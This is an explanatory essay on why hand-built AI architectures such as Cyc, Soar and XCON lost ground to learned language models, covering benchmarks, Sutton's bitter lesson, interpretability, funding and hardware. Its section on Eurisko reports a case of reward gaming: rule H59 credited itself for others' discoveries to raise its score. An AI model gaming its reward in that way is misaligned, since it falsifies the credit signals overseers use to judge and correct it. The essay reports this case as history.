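| 2018 | Rule-based program that gathers knowledge from the web | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language model | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes, from a collection of about 44,000 | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

In 2019, the year a language model passed 90 per cent, Lenat wrote to Wolfram suggesting they team up on "knocking the Winograd sentence pairs out of the park".

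### What passing the test proved

After the 2016 contest, an interview in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* expressed the hope that the test would separate programs with real common sense from those "just using statistics to guess a solution". Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's developers, concluded that the test could not do this. Word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Elazar and colleagues found that scores dropped considerably when they marked answers more strictly and removed clues and overlaps with the training data. Models that chose the right answer also often failed to pick the right explanation for it. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the prize would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any understanding.

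These are good reasons not to treat a high score as proof of general common sense. They do less to explain why hand-built systems lost, since rule-based programs could have exploited the same word associations and published items. The study by Elazar and colleagues also covered only models with extra training for the task, which GPT-3 did not have. The models that Kocijan and colleagues discuss date from 2022 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

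Kocijan and colleagues also admit they were wrong to assume that, because people use common-sense knowledge and reasoning to resolve such pronouns, a program would have to do the same. That mistake bears directly on Cyc. Wolfram goes further and takes language models' success with common sense as a strong sign that common sense does not fundamentally need structured logic. He suspects that a language model could now generate a great many of the statements that people entered into Cyc, though perhaps less reliably and with much more computation than a symbolic system.

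### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known general explanation for results like these. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws on 70 years of AI research. The argument has three premises:

1. Computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. General methods, above all search and learning, keep improving as they get more computing power.
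3. Knowledge that researchers build in helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge eventually holds back progress.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge, and leave the discoveries to the machine.

The first premise fits the period well. In a 2026 interview, Sutton used the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it would have grown about ten-million-fold between Cyc's start in 1984 and the essay in 2019. The cost of adding an assertion to Cyc fell far less, which gave methods that relied mainly on computing a huge advantage over those that relied mainly on labour.

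The evidence for the second premise is stronger for learning than for search. Sutton cites chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997; Go, where search combined with learning from self-play succeeded 20 years later; and speech recognition and computer vision, where statistical methods and then neural networks replaced hand-made descriptions of sounds and shapes. But Cyc's general theorem prover also relied on search, and it failed despite faster computers. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, which everyday questions lack. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing power plus general methods "keeps winning" but asks what range of problems this holds for.

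Sutton's third premise is harder to establish. Built-in knowledge clearly helped at first, as AM's productive first hours and TacAir-Soar's simulated pilots show. The claim that it later does harm rests largely on how researchers behave. They have limited time, grow attached to their approach and make their methods too complicated to benefit from more computing. Sutton concedes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". Some experimental support comes from a reinforcement learning study, cited in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, in which general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. However, the study compared ways of training neural networks and did not test handwritten knowledge about the world.

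### Human knowledge inside learned systems

Replies to Sutton began within a week, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks published *A Better Lesson* (2019). One objection draws on Sutton's own example, computer vision. Many of the successful networks use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. People chose that design because they knew a cup is still a cup wherever it appears in the image. Learned systems also depend on data that people made. Language models learn from human writing, and crowd workers wrote the 44,000 sentences behind RoBERTa's score.

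This objection is right that learned systems depend on human knowledge, but supplying that knowledge takes much less work. Convolution is one general idea that applies to every kind of object, whereas Cyc's staff had to describe each kind separately. The text used to train language models already existed, and nobody had to translate it into logic. Kocijan and colleagues mention models trained on half a trillion words, or about 17,000 words for every assertion in Cyc. Sentences from the web are far less reliable than checked assertions, but there are vastly more of them. Language models also picked up common-sense knowledge from text without a handwritten foundation, which Lenat had considered circular.

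Sutton now thinks that language models support the lesson because they improved by using enormous amounts of computing. He thinks they also illustrate the old mistake, because they take in a great deal of human knowledge and the supply of text is finite. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

Patel replied that imitating people gives a model a useful starting point, because a model that already gets some answers right can then improve by trial and error. According to Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later compared human data to a fossil fuel that gets the process going. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, because people get locked into it. They disagree about how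 long to rely on human data, but neither proposes returning to handwritten rules.

### One error signal for all the parts

Cheap data and computing would not have been enough without a way to turn mistakes into improvements. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. The usual measure of its error is

`error = −ln(p)`

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large". If the model gave "large" a probability of 0.1, the error is 2.3. At 0.2 it would be 1.6.

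The training program then calculates, for each of the network's weights, how a small change would affect the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

`new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error / change in weight)`

An algorithm called backpropagation finds these values for all the weights in one backward pass through the network. Engineers can therefore use a single poor prediction to adjust the parts that represent words, the parts that relate trophies to suitcases and the parts that choose the answer, without working out which part was at fault. In vision, the same procedure trains every stage from detecting edges to naming objects. Engineers used to design these stages separately.

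In a hand-built system, a person has to make each repair. With Cyc's melted statue, for example, someone had to notice the mistake before anyone could add the missing fact. Faults are even harder to trace when several modules work in sequence. If four modules are each right 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chain is right only 66 per cent of the time, and someone has to work out which module caused each failure.

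Soar, NARS and OpenCog all learn, but each of their learning methods changes only its own rules, beliefs or programs. If a Soar robot's vision module mislabels a bowl and the robot picks it up as a result, chunking does not correct the module.

A training signal improves only what the error measures, so a model that predicts human text well will also learn to predict common human mistakes. People also still have to repair the training set-up. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed points out that a simulator built by engineers gets better only "when the humans figure out that something's wrong". The same bottleneck slowed Cyc, though one repair to a simulator can improve everything a system learns in it.

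The signal also usually stops when developers release a model, because they then leave its weights unchanged. Updating a network on one new example at a time can destroy what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An editor can correct one statement in Cyc without changing the others, so single corrections are easier in a hand-built system. Learned systems are better when millions of corrections are needed.

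### Sutton's new company

By 2026, Sutton no longer criticised language models' command of language. He told Sequoia Capital that they are "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in a field that had been "a holdout for symbolic methods", but estimated that fluent language makes up only 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. When Patel pointed out in 2025 that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world responds to its actions.

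In July 2026, Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". One of his remedies for catastrophic forgetting is to give every weight its own learned step size, so that a new example substantially changes only a few weights.

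This would take AI even further from hand-built architectures, because Sutton wants agents to discover even basic concepts like three-dimensional space for themselves. He has not yet shown that it works. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report on a talk Sutton gave that month, he cannot yet build his full design, and general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

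## Whether readable parts make a readable system

Hand-built architectures were originally attractive partly because people can read them, an advantage that agents that discover their own concepts, as Sutton wants, would lose. How much this matters depends on what "read" means. A person may understand a single rule, follow how a program reached one decision, or predict what the whole program will do in cases nobody has tried. Prediction matters most for safety, and it can be hard even when every rule is easy to read.

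### Three rules and a full cabinet

Suppose a program completes customers' orders for small computers. Every part takes one slot, and the cabinet has four. The program starts with two rules:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller, add a controller.
2. If the parts need more slots than the cabinet has, remove a part that the customer did not order.

Later the company finds that its memory boards overheat, and an engineer adds another:

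3. If the order includes a memory board but no fan, add a fan.

| Customer's order | With Rules 1 and 2 | With all three rules |
|---|---|---|
| One drive, one memory board | Finishes with 3 parts | Finishes with 4 parts |
| Two drives, one memory board | Finishes with 4 parts | Never finishes |
| Three drives, one memory board | Never finishes | Never finishes |

With three drives, the controller is a fifth part, so Rule 2 removes it, Rule 1 adds it back, and the program loops forever. The fan causes the same loop in the order with two drives, which worked before the change.

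Anyone reading a printed trace of that order can see why the program is stuck. But the engineer who wrote Rule 3 had little reason to look at Rule 1, which does not mention fans or memory boards, so the new fault would stay hidden until a customer ordered two drives.

Three rules are few enough to check by hand. A program with *n* rules has *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, which is about 281,000 for 750 rules and 19 million for 6,200. Most pairs never affect each other, but the rules do not show which pairs do, and some faults involve more than two rules. For rule languages in general, no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

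### Maintaining XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had this problem with R1, which it renamed XCON. The program checked orders for VAX-11 computers, added missing components and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. It was a commercial success, and by the time it had 2,500 rules, it configured all the VAX-11 systems DEC made in the United States.

DEC received the first version of XCON, with about 750 rules, from Carnegie Mellon in 1980. Polit recalls in *R1 and Beyond* that DEC's maintenance group needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before it could take over the program. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules. The group spent part of that year learning the work, since most were engineers without AI training and none knew the programming language XCON used. DEC later trained maintainers for its expert systems with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.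 Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME.

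Much of this work was needed because DEC kept changing its products, and any program that configured them, readable or not, would have needed updates. But the rule format made it harder to find out what else an update would affect. According to Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, a major difficulty was that large rule-based programs usually did not specify what each rule was for. A rule's text gives its conditions and action, but not whether it was written to finish a stage of the job, handle an exception or stop another rule from acting. Such programs also relied on conflict resolution to choose among matching rules, so a reader could not tell from one rule alone when it would act. Yen and colleagues proposed naming the operation each rule performs and stating explicitly how the program chooses among ways to carry it out.

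Medical programs had a similar problem. MYCIN, an expert system for treating infections, contained rules from human experts, and a program called GUIDON was meant to teach them to medical students. But GUIDON could not justify the rules, because MYCIN did not record how the ideas in each rule were connected. For example, a rule can forbid the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight without including the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. Students can follow such a rule without being able to judge when an exception makes sense.

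### A configurator that product experts could read

A better notation can help a lot. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, which did for AT&T's telephone equipment roughly what XCON did for DEC's computers. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, but PROSE kept nearly all its product knowledge in one place, as descriptions of what a valid product looks like. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots that can hold either signal circuits or monitoring circuits, so PROSE limits the number of signal circuits to seven minus the number of monitoring circuits.

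Product specialists could understand these descriptions with a little help. They inspected the code with the programmers and often corrected misunderstandings about what customers could order. The software also detected many contradictions by itself, some before anyone ran the program. It could do this quickly because its language had no "not" and no full "or", a restriction of the kind Levesque and Brachman had recommended.

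This is the builders' own assessment of a fairly new system, whereas XCON had become difficult over seven years. Even so, PROSE shows that some of XCON's trouble came from how people had written the knowledge down. PROSE also covered a narrow subject. AT&T's engineers had already documented which configurations were acceptable, and nobody has such a document for common sense.

### Cyc's contexts and Soar's learned rules

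Cyc's statements are also descriptions, but a reader has to know which context each one belongs to and what that context inherits from more general ones. Even trained specialists could need minutes to choose a context, so other people probably had trouble navigating the system. Academics outside Cycorp generally found it difficult to use. A single answer could also be hard to follow, as in the Halo chemistry test, where Cyc's explanations were too long.

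The rules that Soar learns by chunking leave out the reasoning behind them. The rule from the eight puzzle still makes sense without that reasoning because the puzzle is simple. If a rule came from a long chain of reasoning, a person would see which facts lead to which conclusion but would need the original trace to find out why.

A reader also cannot tell from a learned rule's text how much work matching it takes, as with the short rule for four-step paths on a grid. Soar cannot look for such problems itself because, as Tambe and colleagues explain, its rules are compiled code that the rest of the system cannot examine. In the version they studied, chunking also never deleted or changed a rule, so a bad one stayed until a person removed it.

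### Eurisko's rule H59

Eurisko, Lenat's program for discovering heuristics, had more access to its own workings than Soar did. It kept every concept and rule in a record with named slots. One slot, called Worth, held a score of up to 1,000. Johnson reports that the score of an energy gun in the spaceship game started at 500 and eventually fell to 100. Another slot named the concept's creator. At first this was always Lenat, but over time it was increasingly the rule that had produced the concept.

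In *EURISKO*, Lenat explains that these records let users ask what a function was for, how long it usually took and why the program had called it. The records also helped Eurisko catch some of its own mistakes. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a thorough test of whether it was. Eurisko sometimes generated rules whose "quick" test took longer than the thorough one, and it used its timing records to detect and correct them. However, when Lenat let the program change the code that controlled it, the changes always caused bugs.

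One generated rule, H59, soon reached nearly the highest possible score, so Lenat examined it. He found that it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Eurisko rewarded rules that found good conjectures, so H59's score kept rising even though it had discovered nothing.

H59's instruction to add a name to a list is easy to read, but it caused trouble only because another part of Eurisko turned the list into credit. Someone checking rules one at a time could therefore have taken H59 for harmless bookkeeping. Lenat might never have noticed a rule that took credit less often. Reading H59 did not stop the practice either, and Lenat had to put a small part of the program where Eurisko's rules could not change it.

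### Are "giant inscrutable matrices" the problem?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and others have objected that nobody can understand neural networks because they consist of "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a table of numbers, and a single block of 4,096 × 512 × 1,024 contains more than two billion of them. Some people conclude that AI should be built from other components. The writer 1a3orn argues against this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), and gives several reasons:

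- General intelligence probably requires a very large number of simple, connected units. Animals became smart by growing more neurons, and neural networks quickly overtook specialised programs that had taken people hundreds of thousands of hours to write.
- Among systems of this kind, matrices are the easiest to study. Their calculations run in step, and anyone can copy the numbers. Artificial neurons that fired at irregular times, or stored their settings in physical devices, would be harder to examine.
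- The difficulty comes mainly from the subject. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so a system that predicts their text well must represent all of it, whatever its components.

From this, 1a3orn predicts that any machine learning model that predicts text as well as today's standard networks will be very hard to interpret at first. The essay's broader thesis is that much more readable alternatives probably do not exist and that looking for them is a distraction. That thesis also covers hand-written programs, which the prediction does not directly address.

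Cyc gives some support to the point about the subject matter. Reading its 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would take one person about 42 working years, and Cyc still covers much less than a language model. PROSE counts against the idea that the subject matter explains everything, because its product knowledge changed about as fast as XCON's but was easier to check.

One reader of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* agreed that readable alternatives look hopeless but thought the essay underrated how much the structure of neural networks adds to the difficulty of understanding them. These networks can use the same neurons for several unrelated ideas, which makes the networks hard to divide into meaningful parts. Another reader imagined a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written entirely in clear code, with a list of facts. Changing "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins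 live in Canada" would add penguins to its poems about Canada and remove them from those about Antarctica. Researchers had already edited a neural network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but in the imagined program anyone could make such a change by editing a line of text. The reader also wondered whether the program would notice that the new fact contradicted others, and a store as large as Cyc's would probably contain quite a few facts that did conflict with it.

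A LessWrong reply to *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* objects that if researchers can translate a network into a readable form, as 1a3orn hopes, then a readable form of the same system exists, and it is reasonable to wish that people had built it directly. This is a fair point about what is possible in principle, but the readable version might be enormous, and people might only be able to find it by training a network first.

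### Audits, repairs and proofs

Readable parts are useful even when people can't predict everything the system will do. An auditor can check whether a rule breaks the law or company policy. When Cyc concluded that a melted statue was still a statue, its staff could find the missing fact and add it.

Readable rules also make some proofs easy. Suppose that Rule 2 in the cabinet example, instead of removing a part, rejected any order that did not fit. The program would then stop on every possible order, including untested ones, because Rules 1 and 3 can each act only once and a rejection ends the run. The proof does not show that the rules are right, for instance that a controller needs only one slot.

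Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many high-stakes decisions, people can use a readable model without giving up accuracy. One of her examples is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret.

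With so few rules, a reader can work out the prediction for every possible person. But the example is weak evidence for hand-built architectures, because a program found the rules by searching through data. The data also came with meaningful labels, such as age and number of offences, which a camera image or a page of text lacks. Rudin discusses readable image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of earlier ones, but they still use a neural network for the comparison.

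### Measuring the cost of readability

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off for language models in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained small networks in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which should make it easier to trace what the neuron does.

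The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

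Some circuits were simple enough to explain in full. In the quotation mark task, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end.

Making a network sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse, though larger networks improved this trade-off. Sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also explained only the circuits for particular tasks, which is closer to following one decision than to predicting everything a network will do.

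## Explanations that do not blame the method: money, secrecy and missing tests

OpenAI can afford to use hundreds of times the usual computing to train networks that are easier to interpret. Most builders of cognitive architectures had a few colleagues and ordinary computers. Their designs may have been sound but stalled for lack of money, suitable machines, outside scrutiny or good tests. There is enough evidence to check each explanation.

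### Forty years of Cyc and one training run

Cyc was probably the best funded of the five projects. It cost about $200 million over four decades, or roughly $5 million a year. AI companies now spend far more than that on computing.

| What the money paid for | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, in total | From 1984 | About $200 million |
| Training GPT-3 | 2020 | Over $4.6 million |
| Training GPT-4 | Released 2023 | More than $100 million |
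| OpenAI's research computing | 2024 | About $5 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | July to September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Fortune (2024). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated OpenAI's spending and gave Anthropic's in *The finances of AI*. At Anthropic's rate of spending, Cyc's whole budget would last less than two days. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive single training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only energy and a share of the hardware's price.

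However, the largest sums came after learned systems were already performing better. GPT-3 solved 88 per cent of the Winograd sentences after a training run that cost about a fortieth as much as Cyc. In 2024, final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing. If the share was similar for GPT-3, the computing behind it cost about $46 million, excluding salaries, which is less than a quarter of Cyc's total.

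More money would have bought Cyc more knowledge. At the project's average cost per assertion, the 100 million assertions that Lenat thought a typical person knows would have cost about $670 million, which Anthropic now spends on computing in about a week. Even that many assertions probably wouldn't have been enough for Cyc to start learning by itself, since it had passed every earlier threshold without doing so.

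Cyc spent most of its money on people, whereas Epoch AI found that hardware makes up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a leading model, and research staff 29 to 49 per cent. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go, because the company had to take on paid work. Even half of $200 million is a lot for a research project.

Lack of money is a better explanation for the smaller projects. The architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed were about 15 years old on average. Five people working that long at Cyc's rate of $100,000 per person-year would cost $7.5 million. A group of that size could hardly build every part of a mind, let alone test the 56 ways OpenCog's eight processes might help one another.

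### The hardware lottery

Funding also achieves more when the available machines suit the idea. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it fits the hardware and software of the time, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers first worked out backpropagation in 1963 and combined it with convolution in 1989, but the field took decades to accept deep networks as promising. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through a single channel, which slows the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games and films, do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor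 cores and four graphics processors.

Hand-built architectures could be another good idea that lacks suitable hardware. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it more expensive to try anything unusual. Her example is capsule networks, a computer vision design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that most AI researchers use. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, far more than a small research group can afford. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about today's language models, whose dominance could lead researchers to neglect better designs that lack efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, because researchers can write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, and so help create a market for them.

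Programming languages and hardware at first favoured hand-built systems, which weakens this defence. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suited logic and rules but were cumbersome for neural networks. Hooker notes that several special-purpose machines of the 1980s also favoured logic programming, including the Connection Machine and the computers of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Ordinary processors, which are good at long and varied sequences of instructions, became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010.

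Soar and Cyc benefited from that speedup without paying for any chip design. But extra speed takes an exponentially growing search only a few steps deeper, and it does little for people who enter knowledge by hand. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But by the early 1980s researchers had identified massive parallel computing as what neural networks lacked, whereas nobody has identified a machine that would remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

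### How neural networks attracted money

Neural network research had been short of money too, and the special chips that engineers built for it around 1990 were too expensive to keep improving. Video games then created a mass market for graphics processors, so researchers could buy suitable hardware that other customers had paid to develop.

They also had results that outsiders could compare. On ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled photographs, accuracy jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as researchers built networks with more layers. Each improvement gave funders reason to expect more from a larger network. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, after a decade of such results.

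Cyc had no comparable record to show investors. Lucid, the company set up to market it, was reportedly to receive "hundreds of millions of dollars" in venture capital. *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc* (Bergman, 2017) reports that the money never came and that the venture failed in 2016. Investors were by then putting large sums into other AI companies, so they probably judged Cyc a poor investment. If so, Cyc was short of money partly because of its lack of progress.

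### What outsiders could see of Cyc

Cycorp never released the full system, so investors and researchers had little evidence for judging it. In an interview that Cycorp (2002) published, Lenat said the company was "100%" committed to OpenCyc, the free subset. He wanted it to be a core that other people could extend and use to connect their own databases.

OpenCyc grew from about 47,000 concepts in an early version to 239,000 in 2012, and people downloaded it at least 60,000 times. At its height, it came with an inference engine and a program for browsing the knowledge base. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, by Matuszek, Cabral and other Cycorp staff, explained the released material to other researchers. But Cycorp kept most of Cyc's knowledge base private, and it withdrew OpenCyc without notice around March 2017. The company said people had confused the fragment with Cyc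 itself. Bergman suspected other reasons, such as the departure of OpenCyc's early advocates and the failure of Lucid, but got no reply when he asked.

Lenat had kept his code private even before Cyc. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that his published account of AM was too vague for anyone to rebuild the program from it, and that the program's control method was probably less simple than he had described. Lenat and Brown conceded that "the code ought to have been provided", but Lenat never released it. It turned up in a Stanford backup archive after his death.

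People who did try Cyc disagreed about it. Bergman used parts of OpenCyc's hierarchy of concepts in his own knowledge base but replaced its entire upper structure because he found problems with how it treated events, actions and situations. Wolfram called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. In a tribute to Lenat, Marcus quotes a researcher whose group had worked with Cyc's representations for decades. The researcher still thought Cyc was the most expressive of the large knowledge bases.

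Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour explicit knowledge in AI, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. They could not tell how much of Cyc dealt with common sense. A year later, Davis suggested that Cycorp design its own task and show Cyc doing well on it. Cyc did take part in DARPA's trials and Project Halo, and in 2009 Cycorp announced a set of "Cyc ATP Challenges" at a competition for theorem-proving programs. Those challenges test how well programs prove theorems rather than how much common sense Cyc has.

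Secrecy probably deprived Cyc of some help and criticism it needed, but it cannot explain what happened to the other projects. Anyone could get the code of Soar, ACT-R, OpenCog or OpenNARS. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that only a third of the architectures they surveyed gave access to their code. They list Soar and ACT-R among those that many outside researchers use, but this use did not make either one broadly competent.

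The companies behind leading language models also keep secrets. Fortune notes that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the exact cost of training it. But outsiders can give a language model their own questions and publish its score without knowing how the company built it, which very few people could do with Cyc.

### Eighty-four architectures and no common test

Newell had seen good work fail to accumulate in experimental psychology. In a 1973 paper, he admired the individual experiments he had been asked to discuss, but was "half distressed and half confused" about where they were leading. According to a summary of the paper, he worried that psychologists would discover an effect, frame the explanation as a choice between two opposites, and run more experiments to decide between them. A typical choice was whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once.

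Newell's remedy was a single program for many tasks, but research on such programs developed a similar problem. Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed 84 architectures and found more than 900 projects that used them. Over a third of the projects reproduced psychological experiments, yet different architectures rarely reproduced the same experiment. The only task that several architectures shared was the Tower of Hanoi, including a variant of it, and they used different human data for it.

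Without a shared test, it is hard to tell which design is better. Comparing every pair of 84 architectures would take 3,486 comparisons. With a shared test, each group could run its own system once and compare its score with everyone else's. Groups could then use the scores to decide which ideas to drop and which to copy.

The published results were also hard to interpret. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often could not tell whether an ability came from the architecture or from something its builders had added for one demonstration. Many papers described a system as "real-time" without reporting timings. Most architectures needed a separate model, knowledge base or set of parameters for each new task. One exception was SPA, a design based on simulated neurons, which could do eight unrelated tasks without a change of settings. Researchers had been calling for better testing since the early 1990s, and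 Kotseruba and Tsotsos still regarded testing as the field's most pressing problem. Researchers had proposed broad tests, including a "Cognitive Decathlon", but most of that work remained theoretical.

Rosenbloom defends a less formal way of working that he calls architectural exploration. He compares it to the voyages of early naturalists, who had to find and classify new species before anyone could test detailed theories about them. He mainly asks whether an architecture works as hoped, how much it covers, how simple and elegant it is, and what insights it leads to. Controlled experiments played a small part in his work, and at times he ran them mostly to get papers published.

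This is a reasonable way to start on a subject that nobody understands. But a field that works this way for decades has trouble recognising a dead end, because builders can find their own designs elegant and insightful long after progress has stopped. Rosenbloom says several workshops and papers tried to establish rigorous ways to evaluate architectures, but none truly succeeded. He also thinks his preference for exploration made it harder to get funding and publish. The lack of tests may therefore have contributed to the lack of money.

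Some researchers had principled reasons to avoid a common test. Wang, for example, held that benchmarks measure skills and not the ability to learn them. ACT-R's developers judged their system by how well it matched human behaviour. Better tests would probably not have rescued the hand-built systems, which did poorly on the common tests that did exist, such as the Winograd challenge. But good tests might have revealed their limits sooner and given researchers time to try something else.

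### Missed forecasts and what would have refuted them

Rosenbloom compares cognitive architectures to scientific research programmes as the philosopher Imre Lakatos described them. In Lakatos's account, a programme has a hard core and a set of auxiliary hypotheses, and researchers protect the core by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses when a prediction fails. The fixed design of a cognitive architecture corresponds to the core, and the knowledge and skills that people add to it correspond to the auxiliary hypotheses.

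Founders often explained slow progress in ways that let them keep their central idea. Lenat at first blamed a shortage of assertions, and in 2023 he named language understanding as the remaining obstacle. Anderson and Lebiere pointed to neglected research topics, and Goertzel pointed to old software. Each of these explanations may have been right.

In 1991 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, wrote that progress in AI depends on experiments that can prove a hypothesis wrong. A fair experiment for Cyc would have been to give it the same kind of newspaper article every year and measure the share of sentences it turned into correct logic without help. If that share had stayed flat while the knowledge base grew tenfold, it would have been strong evidence against the idea that more knowledge would enable Cyc to read.

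Cycorp published a few figures of this kind, but they do not track the same measure over time. Ramanathan Guha and Lenat reported in 1994 that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75 per cent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 Cycorp researchers reported that about half of the sentences from a different system, which gathered facts from the web, were correct. Because the first figure measures grammar and the second truth, they do not show whether Cyc had become better at reading.

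Rosenbloom left Soar in the late 1990s, partly because he saw no way to make it more elegant, and stayed away from cognitive architectures for a decade. Leaving was harder for Lenat, who ran a company, Cycorp, with employees and customers. Cycorp was profitable and its staff owned it, so no outside investor could force it to change course.

### Critics who blamed the method

Several critics doubted the method itself long before language models overtook it. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, started by criticizing his colleagues' habits in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He mocked them for giving programs names that promised too much. The name "General Problem Solver", for instance, had caused needless excitement about a program that solved puzzles. He also wrote that AI was "starving for a few carefully documented failures".

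McDermott had once supported writing down common sense in logic first and building programs to use it later, but by 1987 he had turned against the idea. In *A Critique of Pure Reason*, he argued that this could work only if much of human thinking were deduction, and that most of it is not. Defenders of logic replied that logic can be used to specify what a system knows without specifying how it should think. Cyc takes this approach by separating readable statements from specialised reasoners. But the reasoners needed a great deal of hand work, which supports McDermott's view that people cannot settle the knowledge first and leave the reasoning for later.

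The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more basic objection. From the 1960s on, he argued that people handle everyday situations through skills and bodily experience, which they cannot turn into a list of facts. Any such list would need further facts about when each item is relevant, and those would need more facts in turn. Lenat dismissed the claim that intelligence needs a body as mysticism. Language models have since given both men some support. They learned a good deal of common sense without a body, as Lenat would have thought possible, but without anyone writing it down as facts and rules.

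Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He thought they had gone straight from broad claims about the importance of knowledge to the details of a program, skipping difficult questions such as how a statement's meaning depends on the situation in which someone uses it. Lenat and Feigenbaum preferred to settle such questions by building the system and seeing what happened. Cyc's contexts dealt with part of the problem Smith raised, but they made entering knowledge slower.

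### Which explanations fit which projects

Secrecy is a plausible explanation only for Cyc. Lack of money fits the other four better than Cyc, though the literature has too few budget figures to show how much difference it made. Unsuitable hardware is most plausible for OpenCog, whose graph runs poorly on graphics processors. It may also have held back ACT-R's large memories, but even with faster retrieval, modellers would still have had to write new rules for each task.

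Researchers on all five projects worked without a shared test and stayed committed to a central idea for a long time. This helps to explain why they spent decades on designs that were not becoming much broader, but not why the designs stopped improving. The computation needed for search, the hand-entered knowledge and the separate models for each task explain that better, and all three come from the methods themselves.

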